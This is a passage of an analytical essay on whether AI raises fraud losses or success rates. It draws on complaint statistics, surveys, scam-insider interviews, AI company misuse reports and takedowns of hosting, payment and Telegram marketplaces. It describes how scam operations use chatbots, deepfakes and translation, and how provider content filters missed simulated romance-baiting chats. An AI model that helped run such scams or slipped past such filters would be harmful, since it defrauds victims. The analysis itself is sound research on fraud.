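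The average reported loss is about $40,000 in AI-related complaints, compared with $20,700 in all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the kinds of fraud involved. Investment fraud, which causes far larger losses than most other types, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints and only 7% of all complaints. The difference is therefore weak evidence that AI helps fraudsters take more from each victim.

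| Type of complaint | AI-related complaints | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Tech support | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Employment | 691 | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $1,700 | $1,400 |
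| Everything except investment fraud | 18,008 | $14,500 | $13,100 |
| All complaints | 22,364 | $39,900 | $20,700 |

Suppose AI-related investment frauds had cost victims $118,500 on average, the same as investment frauds in general, and other AI-related complaints had averaged $13,100, the same as non-investment complaints in general. The average loss across all AI-related complaints would still have been $33,600. So about two thirds of the gap between the AI-related average and the overall average arises because investment fraud makes up a larger share of AI-related complaints.

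Most of the remaining third comes from higher losses within investment fraud, where losses in AI-related complaints are 22% above average. AI could have caused this, but people who lose a lot may also write longer complaints and think harder about how they were deceived, and so be more likely to mention AI. In tech support and romance fraud, AI-related losses are about a quarter below average. The figure for business email compromise is based on so few complaints that a few very large transfers could explain it.

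### More complaints or larger losses?

The AI label can't show how much AI adds to fraud, but the totals show how much of the growth in losses comes from more complaints and how much from larger losses per complaint. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion. In 2025 the number of complaints rose by 17% and the average loss per complaint by 7%. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, the rise in complaints accounts for about 70% of the growth in losses.

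The table applies the same split to other figures for 2024–2025.

| Figures | Number of cases | Average loss | Total losses | Share of growth from more cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, all complaints | +17% | +7% | +26% | 70% |
| FBI, investment fraud | +52% | −14% | +32% | over 100% |
| FTC, all fraud reports | +15% | +10% | +27% | about 60% |
| UK, payments that victims made themselves | +7% | +11% | +19% | about 40% |

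The average loss per complaint to the FBI rose 7% because investment fraud, which involves larger-than-average losses, grew from 5.6% to 7.2% of complaints. Had its share stayed the same, the average would have fallen by about 2%, so the rise doesn't mean that a typical fraud became more expensive.

Investment fraud is also where victims mention AI most often, and the growth in its losses came entirely from more complaints. The average loss fell from $137,100 to $118,500, close to its 2023 level of $115,500. This doesn't fit well with the Chainalysis estimates for 2025, in which scammers took much more from fewer people. In the FBI's figures, complaints involving cryptocurrency rose by 21% and losses by 22%, so the average loss hardly changed.

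It would be easy to conclude from the 70% that AI works mainly by multiplying attempts, but a complaint usually comes at the end of a successful fraud:

> complaints = attempts × conversion rate × share of victims who complain + complaints from people who lost nothing

A rise in complaints, like a rise in cryptocurrency transfers, could come from more attempts or a higher success rate. Complaints could also rise without any more victims. If the number of victims stayed the same but the share who complain rose from 11% to 13%, complaints from victims would rise by 18%.

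Changes in how people file complaints, or in how the FBI classifies them, can also have large effects on the figures. The number of phishing complaints barely changed between 2024 and 2025, at just over 190,000, while losses tripled from $70 million to $216 million. This may not reflect a higher success rate, because the category probably no longer contains the same kinds of complaints. People aged 60 and over filed 1% of phishing complaints in 2023 and 25% in 2025, and fraudsters are unlikely to have changed their targets that much in two years.

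### Whose losses reach the authorities

Most victims never complain to a federal agency. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 US adults, found that victims reported only 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. The share was 3% for losses under $125, 11% for losses from $125 to $1,999, and 20% for larger losses.

Economic theory predicts that when attempts cost less, it becomes worthwhile to target people who have little money. If AI multiplies attempts in this way, many of the new victims will lose small sums and not report them to a federal agency, so complaint figures will miss a large part of the increase. Gallup's survey and the FBI's figures describe very different kinds of fraud, with a median loss of $500 in the survey and an average loss of $20,700 in the FBI's figures.

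Estimates of total fraud losses, including unreported ones, vary widely. People reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to the FTC. The agency also estimated that actual losses in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion. Gallup puts the 2025 total at $68 billion, with a 95% interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. Because total losses are so uncertain, a 27% rise in reported losses could easily come from changes in reporting.

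The FTC's figures are also not an independent check on the FBI's, because the FTC's database combines reports from nearly 180 sources, including the FBI's IC3.

### The share of reporters who lost money

The FTC publishes one figure that resembles a conversion rate, the share of people reporting a fraud who lost money to it. People can also report scam attempts that failed. The share who lost money rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, while the number of reports stayed about the same.

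Because the total number of reports was stable, the number of people reporting a loss must have risen by about 41%, and the number reporting a failed attempt must have fallen by about 15%. Total losses rose by 25%, so the average loss among those who lost money fell by about 11%. These are figures we might see if fraudsters had suddenly become more convincing to ordinary people.

These figures would look the same if more victims had chosen to report their losses and fewer people had reported obvious scams. The share covers only people who contacted the FTC or one of its partners, and hardly anyone does that for each suspicious text they delete.

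The share of reports that involve a loss also depends on who files them. In *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, 51% of reports from people aged 19 and under involved a loss, compared with 21% of those from people aged 80 and over. Older people may report more of the attempts they see through, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that teenagers are easier to fool. If older people start filing a larger share of the reports, the overall percentage involving a loss will fall even if nobody has become harder to deceive.

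New data sources can have a similar effect. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025) announced five additional contributors that mostly supply reports of imposter scams, in which fraudsters pose as a business or government office. About four in five of the roughly one million people who reported such scams in 2025 had lost nothing, according to Quartz (2026). More of these reports will lower the overall share of reports that involve a loss.

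A single mass campaign can also make fraud look less successful by lowering the share of reports that involve a loss. Reports of government imposters rose by 40% in 2025, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls, according to the FTC (2026). Suppose another 200,000 people had reported such texts in 2024, on top of the 2.6 million reports the FTC received, and 5% of those 200,000 had lost money. The share of reports with a loss would have been under 36% instead of 38%, even though 10,000 more people had lost money.

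The jump from 27% to 38% is large enough that it probably reflects some real change, but it's weak evidence that AI made fraud more persuasive. Researchers would need to follow one type of scam, reported through the same channels by people of similar ages, to use the share as a measure of the success rate.

### Asking victims about AI

A survey avoids some of these problems because it also reaches victims who never complained. Gallup asked people whether they or anyone in their household had been "deceived by a scammer into losing money or providing access to a financial account" in 2025. About 6% of adults said they had personally lost money this way, which corresponds to 15.1 million people.

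Respondents then answered questions about their household's most expensive scam of the year. One question was "Did the scam include any of the following?", followed by a list of features such as an advance fee, an investment opportunity, and AI or a deepfake. Respondents said that 12% of these scams included AI or a deepfake.

That is over five times the share in the FBI's complaints. Much of the difference probably arises because the question's list prompts people to consider AI, while someone writing a complaint has to bring it up. The two groups also suffered different frauds. The 12% represents fewer than 60 of 472 people, and Gallup puts the margin of error at about five percentage points.

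Gallup warns that victims may not be able to tell whether a scam used AI. Listeners in the survey of 4,100 people often doubted that human callers were human, so some of Gallup's respondents may have blamed AI for scams that didn't use it. Others will have answered no because they didn't know that AI had translated the messages.

Even if the 12% figure were accurate, we couldn't tell from it whether AI makes scams more successful. As with AI-written spam, we would also need to know what share of all attempts used AI. Gallup didn't ask whether the failed attempts involved AI, and most people delete those too quickly to judge.

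### British figures

British banks record the frauds they find as well as those their customers report, so their figures depend less on whether victims contact the authorities. They counted a record 4.06 million cases in 2025, up 11%, according to Payment Expert (2026). But most of these were unauthorised payments, chiefly card fraud, in which a criminal uses someone's card or account without permission and may never speak to the victim. The average loss was only about £185. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, also counts each defrauded card or account separately, so one victim can account for several cases.

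Authorised push payment fraud is more relevant because the victim is tricked into making the transfer. Losses from it rose by 19% to £576.4 million, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5%. Computer Weekly reports a 7% rise in cases, which would mean that larger losses per case account for about 60% of the growth in losses, the reverse of the pattern in the FBI's figures.

The British split is approximate, however. Computer Weekly gives a total of over 280,000 cases, while Tennant's *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* gives 248,070. UK Finance may also have revised its earlier figures, because a 19% rise implies losses of about £484 million in 2024, while Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025) put that year's total at more than £450 million.

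Tennant attributes the growth in British fraud largely to criminals' use of AI, but the case counts give this little support. According to Which?, authorised fraud cases fell by 20% in 2024, when AI tools were already cheap and widely available. Cases then rose by 7% in 2025, which would leave them about 14% below their 2023 level if the two percentages are comparable. AI may still have made the remaining frauds more profitable or prevented a larger fall. UK Finance credits better detection and public awareness for the 2024 drop, and either could hide an increase in attempts.

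The newest British data, by contrast, show smaller losses per case. Open Banking (2026) tracks payments that other companies' apps and websites start directly from a customer's bank account. In the first quarter of 2026, fraud on these payments became more frequent, but the average loss fell to £676. This would fit cheaper attempts aimed at more people, but the data cover only one quarter and one type of payment.

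British banks also estimate how much fraud they stop. According to Payment Expert, they prevented £1.68 billion in 2025, or 70p of every pound that criminals tried to take. This is a kind of failure rate, but only for frauds that reached the payment stage. Banks have no record of the far more numerous messages that people ignored.

### The missing number

The most useful figure would be the number of scam attempts an average person receives in a year. Combined with the number of victims, it would give a success rate, and measuring both every year would show whether attempts or the success rate had risen.

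Surveys give an approximate measure of how often people face scam attempts. When Gallup asked how often people experienced attempted scams through each of several channels, 41% reported attempts at least daily through one or more channels. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, most adults reported daily attempts, according to Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026).

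These answers give a rough upper limit on the conversion rate. If 41% of America's 267 million adults received just one attempt a day, they would receive 40 billion a year. With 15.1 million victims, about one attempt in 2,600, or 0.04%, would have succeeded. The true rate is probably well below this, since many people receive several attempts a day and the other 59% of adults receive some too. But people may count five messages from one fraudster as five attempts, and some victims lost money more than once, both of which would make the true rate higher.

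At that rate, there are thousands of failed attempts for every success, but the FTC receives fewer than two reports of failed attempts for every reported loss. Almost all failures are missing from the FTC's figures, so a small change in people's willingness to report them could outweigh the effect of a real change in how persuasive scams are.

Gallup's frequency question can't detect growth among the people who receive the most attempts, because its top answer is "once a day or more". Someone who went from two attempts a day to 20 would give the same answer both times. The survey is also too small to detect modest changes in the number of victims. If Gallup repeated it with the same sample size, that number would have to change by nearly a fifth to be distinguishable from sampling error.

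One survey, by the security company F-Secure, does compare trends in exposure and success. According to TechRadar, it found that exposure to scams was growing more slowly than before while scammers were getting better at making money from their attacks. Taken at face value, this suggests a higher success rate or larger losses more than it suggests a growing number of attempts. But the survey measured exposure as the share of people who encounter scams each month, and that share, about half, can level off while each person receives more messages. F-Secure also estimated 40 million American victims in a year, compared with Gallup's 15 million, so the two surveys probably define a victim differently.

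None of these surveys counts attempts per person. A diary study could count them by asking a representative sample to save every suspicious message and log every suspicious call for one week each year. Few participants would fall victim in a single week, so a larger survey would still have to count victims. The diary would also miss messages that filters blocked and scams that participants didn't recognise. But it would give researchers a collection of messages that reached ordinary people, and they could run AI detectors on it every year.

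## What insiders, investigators and AI companies report

Most victims can't tell whether a fraudster used AI. The people who ran the fraud know, and AI companies can read what scammers typed into their models. Both groups say scammers use AI heavily, mostly to translate and write messages, but neither has measured how much AI changes the share of targets who pay.

### What scam workers use AI for

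Gressel and colleagues interviewed their 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors whom the researchers reached through charities, survivor networks and field contacts. The other 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed then reported using ChatGPT daily. Thirty said they were told to connect through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Managers banned Chinese models because they feared government surveillance. Workers mostly used ChatGPT manually, pasting in a rough draft or a victim's messages and copying out the result.

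If the sample had been random, 34 identical answers out of 34 would mean that at least about 90% of workers used ChatGPT. It wasn't random, and some of the 34 may have worked in the same compound, but AI use is still very unlikely to have been rare. The scams that Chainalysis couldn't link to AI vendors therefore probably included many that used ChatGPT.

The table sorts the uses by their most likely effect. The insiders did not measure these effects, so the sorting is an interpretation. "Routine" means at least 75% of the 34 insiders described that kind of use, and "emerging" means fewer than 35% did.

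| Use | How common | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Translating messages | Routine | Reach into new languages |
| Polishing tone and fluency | Routine | Persuasion |
| Drafting replies from the chat history | Routine | Cost saving |
| Short face-swapped video calls | Routine | Persuasion |
| Writing many versions of an opening message | Emerging | Cost saving |
| Sharing prompts that have worked well | Emerging | Persuasion |
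| One worker running several AI-written chats | Emerging | Cost saving |

Translation is the hardest use to classify because its effect depends on what the alternative would have been. One worker spoke no English and preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. Without any translation tool, this worker couldn't have approached English speakers, so AI adds attempts. Compared with Google Translate, it makes the same attempts more convincing. If the compound would otherwise have needed to find a fluent English speaker, AI saves it money.

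Face-swapping also has more than one effect. An all-male team posing as soldiers kept a laptop with face-swapping software for video calls, so several men could share one persona and work on several targets at once.

Some insiders thought AI made them more persuasive. An AI specialist said AI saved time and made the scripts more convincing, and a worker had heard the same from a supervisor. Neither compared the number of victims before and after AI was introduced. The compounds already had tested scripts and trained their workers in emotional manipulation, so AI had to improve on material that was already professional.

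The interviews also provide some of the evidence that Herley's theory of targeting lacked. Workers must find out a target's job, city, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then drops people who have little money, rarely reply or keep raising doubts. Under Herley's rule, scammers should screen targets this way when conversations take a lot of work. Gressel and colleagues don't report that compounds have begun keeping weaker prospects since they adopted AI.

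One reason may be that senior staff still handle the final stage, improvising when a victim resists and running the fake trading platform. If they are already busy, twice as many trusting victims won't produce twice as many payments. The compound could send them only the richest victims, and cheaper chat would then raise the loss per victim more than the number of victims.

### Is coerced labour still cheaper than a model?

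The insiders who said trafficked labour was cheaper than an AI model gave no wages or prices, so their claim can only be checked roughly.

A compound that uses coerced workers still pays for their recruitment, food and lodging, and for protection from local authorities. It recovers some of this money from the workers, and one insider received a bill for breathing sea air. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that kept records of its workers' debts, salary deductions and fines.

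Compounds can also make money by ransoming workers. One family paid $40,000 to get a relative out of Myanmar, about four years' pay for twelve-hour days at the global average wage of $2.25 an hour. Operators who can collect such ransoms have a reason to hold people even if software can do the typing for less.

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, for both the text a model reads and the text it writes. Before each reply, the model has to reread its persona and at least part of the earlier conversation, so reading makes up most of the cost. If a worker sends 350 messages a day of about 50 tokens each, a small model that reads 4,000 tokens per message would cost about $1.50 a day, assuming prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. A large model at five times those prices, reading 20,000 tokens per message, would cost about $35 a day.

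A twelve-hour day at the global average wage costs $27. The insiders could therefore have been right about a large model that rereads long chats, but not about a small model with a short memory. Short chats have become cheap, and Squire's simulated marketplace scam cost 1.5 cents per conversation. By late 2026 the insiders' claim is probably no longer true for routine messages, because even an unpaid captive costs more than $1.50 a day to feed, house and guard.

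Replacing a worker entirely is harder. Token prices don't include the cost of paying developers to build the system or of getting new accounts whenever an AI company bans the old ones. Workers also do jobs that a text model can't, such as appearing on video calls.

How scam operations spend their money is probably better evidence than this calculation, but it is mixed. The Cambodian network was still advertising for human "chatters" while it used ChatGPT, promising them flights, meals, accommodation and visas. Some of these promises were probably false, but the network evidently still wanted people to type. UNICRI (2026), a United Nations institute that studies crime, cites an estimate that at least 300,000 people work in scam centres, many of them trafficked.

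Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a different operation, a Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps, that already used AI for most of its chat. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but about three in four profiles were personas run by Anthropic's Claude models. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people.

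That is about seven messages per user per day. If one person can handle 50 users, the studio would have needed up to 500 people to do the same work. It hired gig workers for the remaining profiles and paid them for each message, video call and social media follow. Their main job was to convince users that the apps were genuine.

The studio could have hired more of them but chose AI for most of the text. This suggests that AI was cheaper than voluntary paid workers, or at least easier to expand, but it doesn't show that AI is cheaper than captive workers.

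### What AI companies found on their platforms

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that every scam operation the company had banned that year used AI mainly to scale up and work more efficiently. Most requests were for simple tasks such as translation. One scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places.

This is the clearest statement from any AI company in favour of the cost explanation, but it describes how scammers used the tool, not how victims responded. One Cambodian operation invited people to WhatsApp groups in which half a dozen accounts discussed their investments. The scammers had invented the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. This saved them work, but it also produced a group of apparently satisfied investors whose only purpose was to persuade the people invited.

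OpenAI gives more detail on two operations in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The first, which it calls Date Bait, targeted Indonesian men through social media ads aimed at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and asked what kind of woman and relationship the man wanted. It then sent him to Telegram, where human operators and automated replies continued the conversation.

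Next, a "mentor" using ChatGPT pressed him to pay for a series of increasingly expensive tasks, such as buying a VIP card or supporting a woman in a competition. The scammers called the final and largest payment the "kill".

Date Bait used a chatbot for the stage at which most people drop out and kept human workers for those who were likely to pay. The scammers lose almost nothing if many men abandon the chatbot. OpenAI thinks the ads were a key driver of engagement. It also thinks that, across the scams it has disrupted, the way scammers reach people plays a significant role however much AI they use.

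In the second operation, False Witness, scammers offered to recover money that people had lost in earlier scams. They posed as lawyers and US officials, and most often used ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes asking for American English or a lawyer's style. They also used it to make fake bar association cards, which matter mainly because a doubtful victim may ask for proof, though they also save a designer's fee.

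The table compares these operations with the Cambodian network and the dating apps.

| Operation | What AI did | What people still did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date Bait | Ads, first chat, translation, drafting | Pressed targets for money | Probably hundreds of victims a month |
| False Witness | Translation, lawyers' messages, forged documents | Dealt with targets and collected fees | Some victims may have lost thousands of dollars |
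| Cambodian network | Personas, translation, fake documents, staff administration | Chatted with targets | Possibly hundreds of targets, total losses unknown |
| Dating apps | Wrote as about three quarters of the profiles | Video calls and social media follows | At least 25,000 users, losses unknown |

None of these results is a conversion rate. OpenAI's figures come mainly from what the scammers typed. OpenAI couldn't verify those claims, and a worker may exaggerate results to please a supervisor.

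OpenAI may have better data. The Date Bait scammers used ChatGPT to track the performance of their lead-generation, reception and supervisor teams, and to produce daily reports with each target's status and expected "kill". If those records show how many people entered and left each stage, OpenAI could estimate where targets dropped out and how often the AI-assisted scam succeeded. It would still lack a success rate for the same scam without AI.

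The dating apps showed users both AI and people in the same feed, so the studio could have compared how much users spent talking to each. The comparison would still be imperfect because the gig workers also had AI help. For each reply, a smaller model generated three messages and the worker tapped one. Anthropic gives no spending figures for either group.

AI can also increase the number of fraudsters. Anthropic (2025) described a romance-scam bot that its operator offered to other scammers as a service on Telegram. Someone with no technical skill could use it to write dating messages.

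OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. The estimate depends on how much of the scammers' use OpenAI detects. If it misses half, the ratio falls to at most 1.5. Still, if even a modest share of these checks prevents a payment, ChatGPT could lower the success rate of some scams while raising it for others.

### Police and United Nations findings

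INTERPOL goes much further than the AI companies and says that AI agents can plan and carry out entire fraud schemes. Its example is Anthropic's August 2025 threat report. But the steps INTERPOL lists are stealing passwords, breaking into systems, choosing valuable data and writing ransom notes. These are steps in hacking and extortion, which don't require anyone to believe a false story for weeks, so the example is weak evidence that an agent could run a romance or investment scam from start to finish.

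A press release from INTERPOL (2026) repeats the 4.5-fold profitability figure without crediting Chainalysis, which makes it look like a police finding.

INTERPOL reports that its members issued 54% more fraud-related alerts and requests in 2025 than in 2024. The rise could be due to more fraud or to more effort by police, and INTERPOL says that law enforcement is cooperating better.

INTERPOL says trafficked workers reported being told to try sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images, when an investment scam failed. It has also received reports from all regions of AI-generated images in sextortion cases. With AI, the blackmailer no longer needs a real picture. Someone who saw through the investment story might still pay, so the share of targets who lose money could rise even if the story is no more convincing.

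The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2024), which has tracked the criminal market around scam centres, found that mentions of deepfakes on the platforms it monitored had risen by more than 600%. Mentions can include advertisements and idle talk, so they measure interest better than use. UNODC also estimated that scam victims in East and Southeast Asia lost $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023.

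According to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*, UNODC's 2026 assessment documents the use of generative AI, deepfakes and automated fraud, and estimates regional scam losses at up to $114.1 billion in 2025. That is about three times the upper estimate for 2023, though the two estimates may not cover the same losses. Fortune (2026), citing the same assessment, reports hundreds of scam compounds across Southeast Asia. Growth on this scale could come from more compounds and workers as well as from AI, and the loss totals don't separate these causes.

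Hughes, Collier and Thomas found limited disruption on criminal forums. This doesn't necessarily contradict the compound interviews, because forum users are often individuals or small groups with no large staff of typists for AI to assist.

### The Arup video call

One successful fraud against a company can be worth thousands of small frauds. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, seemingly from the firm's finance chief in Britain, requesting a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing.

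A video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and several colleagues removed the employee's doubt. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had prepared the fake video in advance from existing recordings.

The loss was about 200 times the average loss reported in business email compromise complaints to the FBI. If the fraudsters kept 60% of it, they could have spent $10,000 preparing each attempt and covered their costs with one success in every 1,500 attempts.

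In this case, AI seems to have made the fraud more convincing. The written message had already made the employee suspicious, and even a skilled impostor would struggle to pass for several people the target might recognize. But the fraudsters also needed to know whom to impersonate and whom to approach, and to have bank accounts that could receive millions.

### Who sees which frauds

AI companies see only activity on their own platforms, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are notable and novel rather than typical misuse, so they probably make fraud look more automated than it is. OpenAI's statement about every scam operation it banned in 2025 is less selective, but it still leaves out operations the company never found.

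Content filters may miss scams that rely on friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting chats, covering only first contact and trust-building, and ran three companies' filters on them. The filters flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of the chats, and every flag was a false alarm about an innocent message. One of these filters flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scams, in which the fraudster makes threats. Companies can still catch accounts whose chats pass the filters, because they also look for suspicious account activity and exchange tips, as when WhatsApp alerted OpenAI to the Cambodian network.

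Anthropic had the same difficulty with the dating apps. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and Anthropic could not tell from any one exchange that the studio was charging people who thought they were talking to a human. The studio also used other companies' models for images and suggested replies, so no single provider could see the whole operation from its own records.

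Investigators mostly see the operations they catch, and a compound with hundreds of captives is easier to find than a few people running software from an apartment. If scams become more automated, police evidence could therefore increasingly overrepresent the less automated ones.

Rescued workers know their own part of the business best. One told Gressel and colleagues about not knowing how the compound took the money, because another team took over once the victim trusted the persona. Workers also know only what happened before they left, and none of the published interviews is later than 2025.

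## What happens when accounts, hosting or payments are cut off

Fraudsters often buy or rent complementary inputs, such as accounts, hosting and money laundering, from other criminals. Occasionally, police, regulators or technology companies cut off one of these inputs for thousands of fraudsters at once. Each cutoff is a natural experiment on how scarce the input was. If fraudsters can easily replace it, fraud dips briefly and the input's price hardly moves; otherwise, fraud stays down or the price rises.

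### How a cash-out limit changes the value of AI

Deceiving someone pays only if the money goes through and the fraudster can keep it:

> completed frauds = the smaller of successful deceptions and cash-out capacity

The hypothetical operation in the first worked example made 100,000 attempts and had 50 victims, each yielding $1,200 after cash-out. Suppose its mule accounts can handle payments from at most 80 victims. If attempts become ten times cheaper and it makes a million of them, it deceives 140 people. If its messages become twice as convincing instead, it deceives 100. In both cases it collects from only 80, so it receives $96,000 after cash-out, spends $20,000 on attempts and $10,000 on fixed costs, and makes a profit of $66,000.

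If filters or account bans prevent the operation from delivering more than 100,000 attempts, cheaper attempts save it only $18,000, while more convincing ones bring in 50 more victims.

| Limit | Profit if attempts cost a tenth as much | Profit if messages are twice as convincing |
|---|---|---|
| None | $138,000 | $90,000 |
| Delivery: 100,000 attempts | $48,000 | $90,000 |
| Cash-out: 80 victims | $66,000 | $66,000 |

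The $66,000 figure applies only if the fraudsters keep deceiving people whose money they can't collect. If they stopped at 80 victims, they would make $78,000 in profit from 400,000 cheap attempts or $70,000 from 80,000 convincing ones. When cash-out is limited, AI therefore helps fraudsters mainly by reducing what they spend to find the same 80 victims.

Launderers could also take much of the gain, since they control what the fraudster is short of. In either case where the fraudster's profit is $66,000, raising the launderers' cut from 40% to 62.5% of each payment would return that profit to the original $30,000.

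A cash-out limit also distorts the conversion rate. The more convincing messages deceive 0.1% of targets, up from 0.05%, but only 0.08% lose money. Someone who counted only the people who lost money would conclude that AI had made the fraud 60% more effective, even though it had doubled the share of targets deceived.

### Hosting: the McColo shutdown

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of several botnets (networks of hijacked computers) such as Storm. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008) attributed more than 75% of the world's daily spam to these botnets. On 11 November 2008, McColo's two internet providers cut it off after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation.

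Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of spam senders, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60% after McColo lost its internet connection. When McColo got back online for a few hours through another provider, its botnets started sending again until that provider dropped it too. This is unusually clear evidence that the lost connection caused the fall.

The drop in spam after the McColo shutdown didn't last. Two weeks later, one security firm put spam at less than half its old level and another at about two thirds. Hines (2009), in *Google*, reported that spam measured by Google's Postini division was back to its old volume by the second half of March, about four months after the shutdown. DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown*, also found that volume recovered fully, although there were fewer spammers than before.

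The shutdown probably prevented fewer sales and frauds than the 60% suggests. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined the email arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. For some of those customers, the provider rejected email sent to addresses that didn't exist. These rejections fell from up to 900,000 a day before the shutdown to about 50,000 after it. Much of the spam it stopped could therefore never have reached anyone.

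Estimates of the worldwide fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus thought the low estimates came from places that counted spam after blocklists had removed most of it. The amount of spam reaching inboxes may have fallen much less than the total sent. If so, the conversion rate per email sent rose after the shutdown even though the emails had not improved.

### Card payments: the banks behind spam

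Spammers found payment harder to replace. Around 2010, researchers bought drugs, herbal remedies, replica watches and software from shops that advertised through spam, and identified the banks that took the money. Only 13 banks handled the 76 purchases they could trace, and three of those banks served the shops advertised in over 95% of the spam.

Shops could rent hosting for as little as $30 a month, buy domain names for under $1 each, and replace either almost at once. The researchers found no one who would set up a new card payment account in less than five days, and applying directly to a bank could take weeks.

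A follow-up study covered 40 sales networks over about two years. During that time, owners of the copied brands complained to the card companies about some of the networks' accounts. Nearly all of those accounts disappeared within 30 days. The researchers then checked how each network handled its next sale.

| Next purchase after an account disappeared | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
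|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

The researchers considered the complaints effective, and they probably were against counterfeit software. Purchases stopped after 6 of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that didn't. The company behind the software complaints had pursued every software network and each new account the networks opened. But across all the networks, complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks and rarely put them out of business. Changing banks was expensive because the old bank often kept a reserve, which could exceed $1 million.

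Pressure on payments also reduced the share of customers who bought something. One drug-selling network began asking new customers for photo identification to weed out investigators. One of its advertisers complained that the conversion rate for new customers had dropped to zero.

These shops sold real products to willing customers, who could shop elsewhere if paying became awkward, so the results may not carry over to fraud. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, found something similar at a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After it lost access to PayPal, customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. In a romance-baiting scam, however, the victim has spent weeks talking to a scammer they trust as a friend, who can help them use an unfamiliar payment method.

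### Telegram marketplaces

Many scammers now buy stolen data, fake websites and money laundering services through guarantee marketplaces, which are networks of Chinese-language Telegram chat groups. The marketplace holds the buyer's payment until the vendor delivers. The largest, Huione Guarantee, handled at least $31 billion after it opened in 2021, according to RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, written by Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the tracing firm Elliptic.

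In May 2025 the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN, proposed cutting off Huione's parent company from American banks, and Telegram removed the marketplace's channels. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure regarding Huione Group* (2025) made the ban final that October.

Vendors moved within weeks. Huione Guarantee sent them to Tudou Guarantee, a marketplace it partly owned, and Tudou's daily inflows rose nearly 70-fold, according to TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services*. Xinbi, a rival that Telegram had banned on the same day, came straight back to the app, and its inflows rose by almost 90%. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* reports that Elliptic found no lasting fall in the marketplaces' combined volume a month after the closure.

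An arrest then disrupted Tudou further. On 6 January 2026, authorities detained Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. Prosecutors accuse the group of running scam compounds, and it denies wrongdoing. The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) reports that activity in Tudou's main cryptocurrency wallets dropped suddenly in the days after his arrest, and Tudou closed.

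Xinbi again gained business. TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* found that Xinbi's daily inflows nearly doubled between May and December 2025, while Huione's fell by almost 100% and Tudou's by about 74%. By the time of Robinson's 2026 commentary, Xinbi was handling $35 million a day.

In September 2026 the US government sanctioned Xinbi, obtained a warrant to seize its Telegram channels and took $52.8 million from 52 wallets (Reddick, 2026, *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*). That sum equals about a day and a half of Xinbi's turnover, so the sanctions and the loss of its channels probably matter more. Xinbi said it would switch to a cryptocurrency that is harder to seize, and Robinson expected it to try to rebuild but find this very difficult.

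These figures measure money passing through marketplaces, not money taken from victims, and some of it comes from other crimes. Still, if Huione's closure had made it much harder for scammers to cash out, their cryptocurrency income should have fallen. Chainalysis estimates that it rose in 2025.

Telegram may be harder to replace than any one marketplace. When Huione tried to move its customers to another chat app, few followed, while Xinbi stayed on Telegram and grew. Robinson points out that all these marketplaces depend on two companies, Telegram for chat groups and Tether for the digital dollars customers pay with. Telegram had allowed Xinbi's new channels to operate, arguing that such markets help Chinese users get around limits on moving money abroad.

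### Phishing kits and scam compounds

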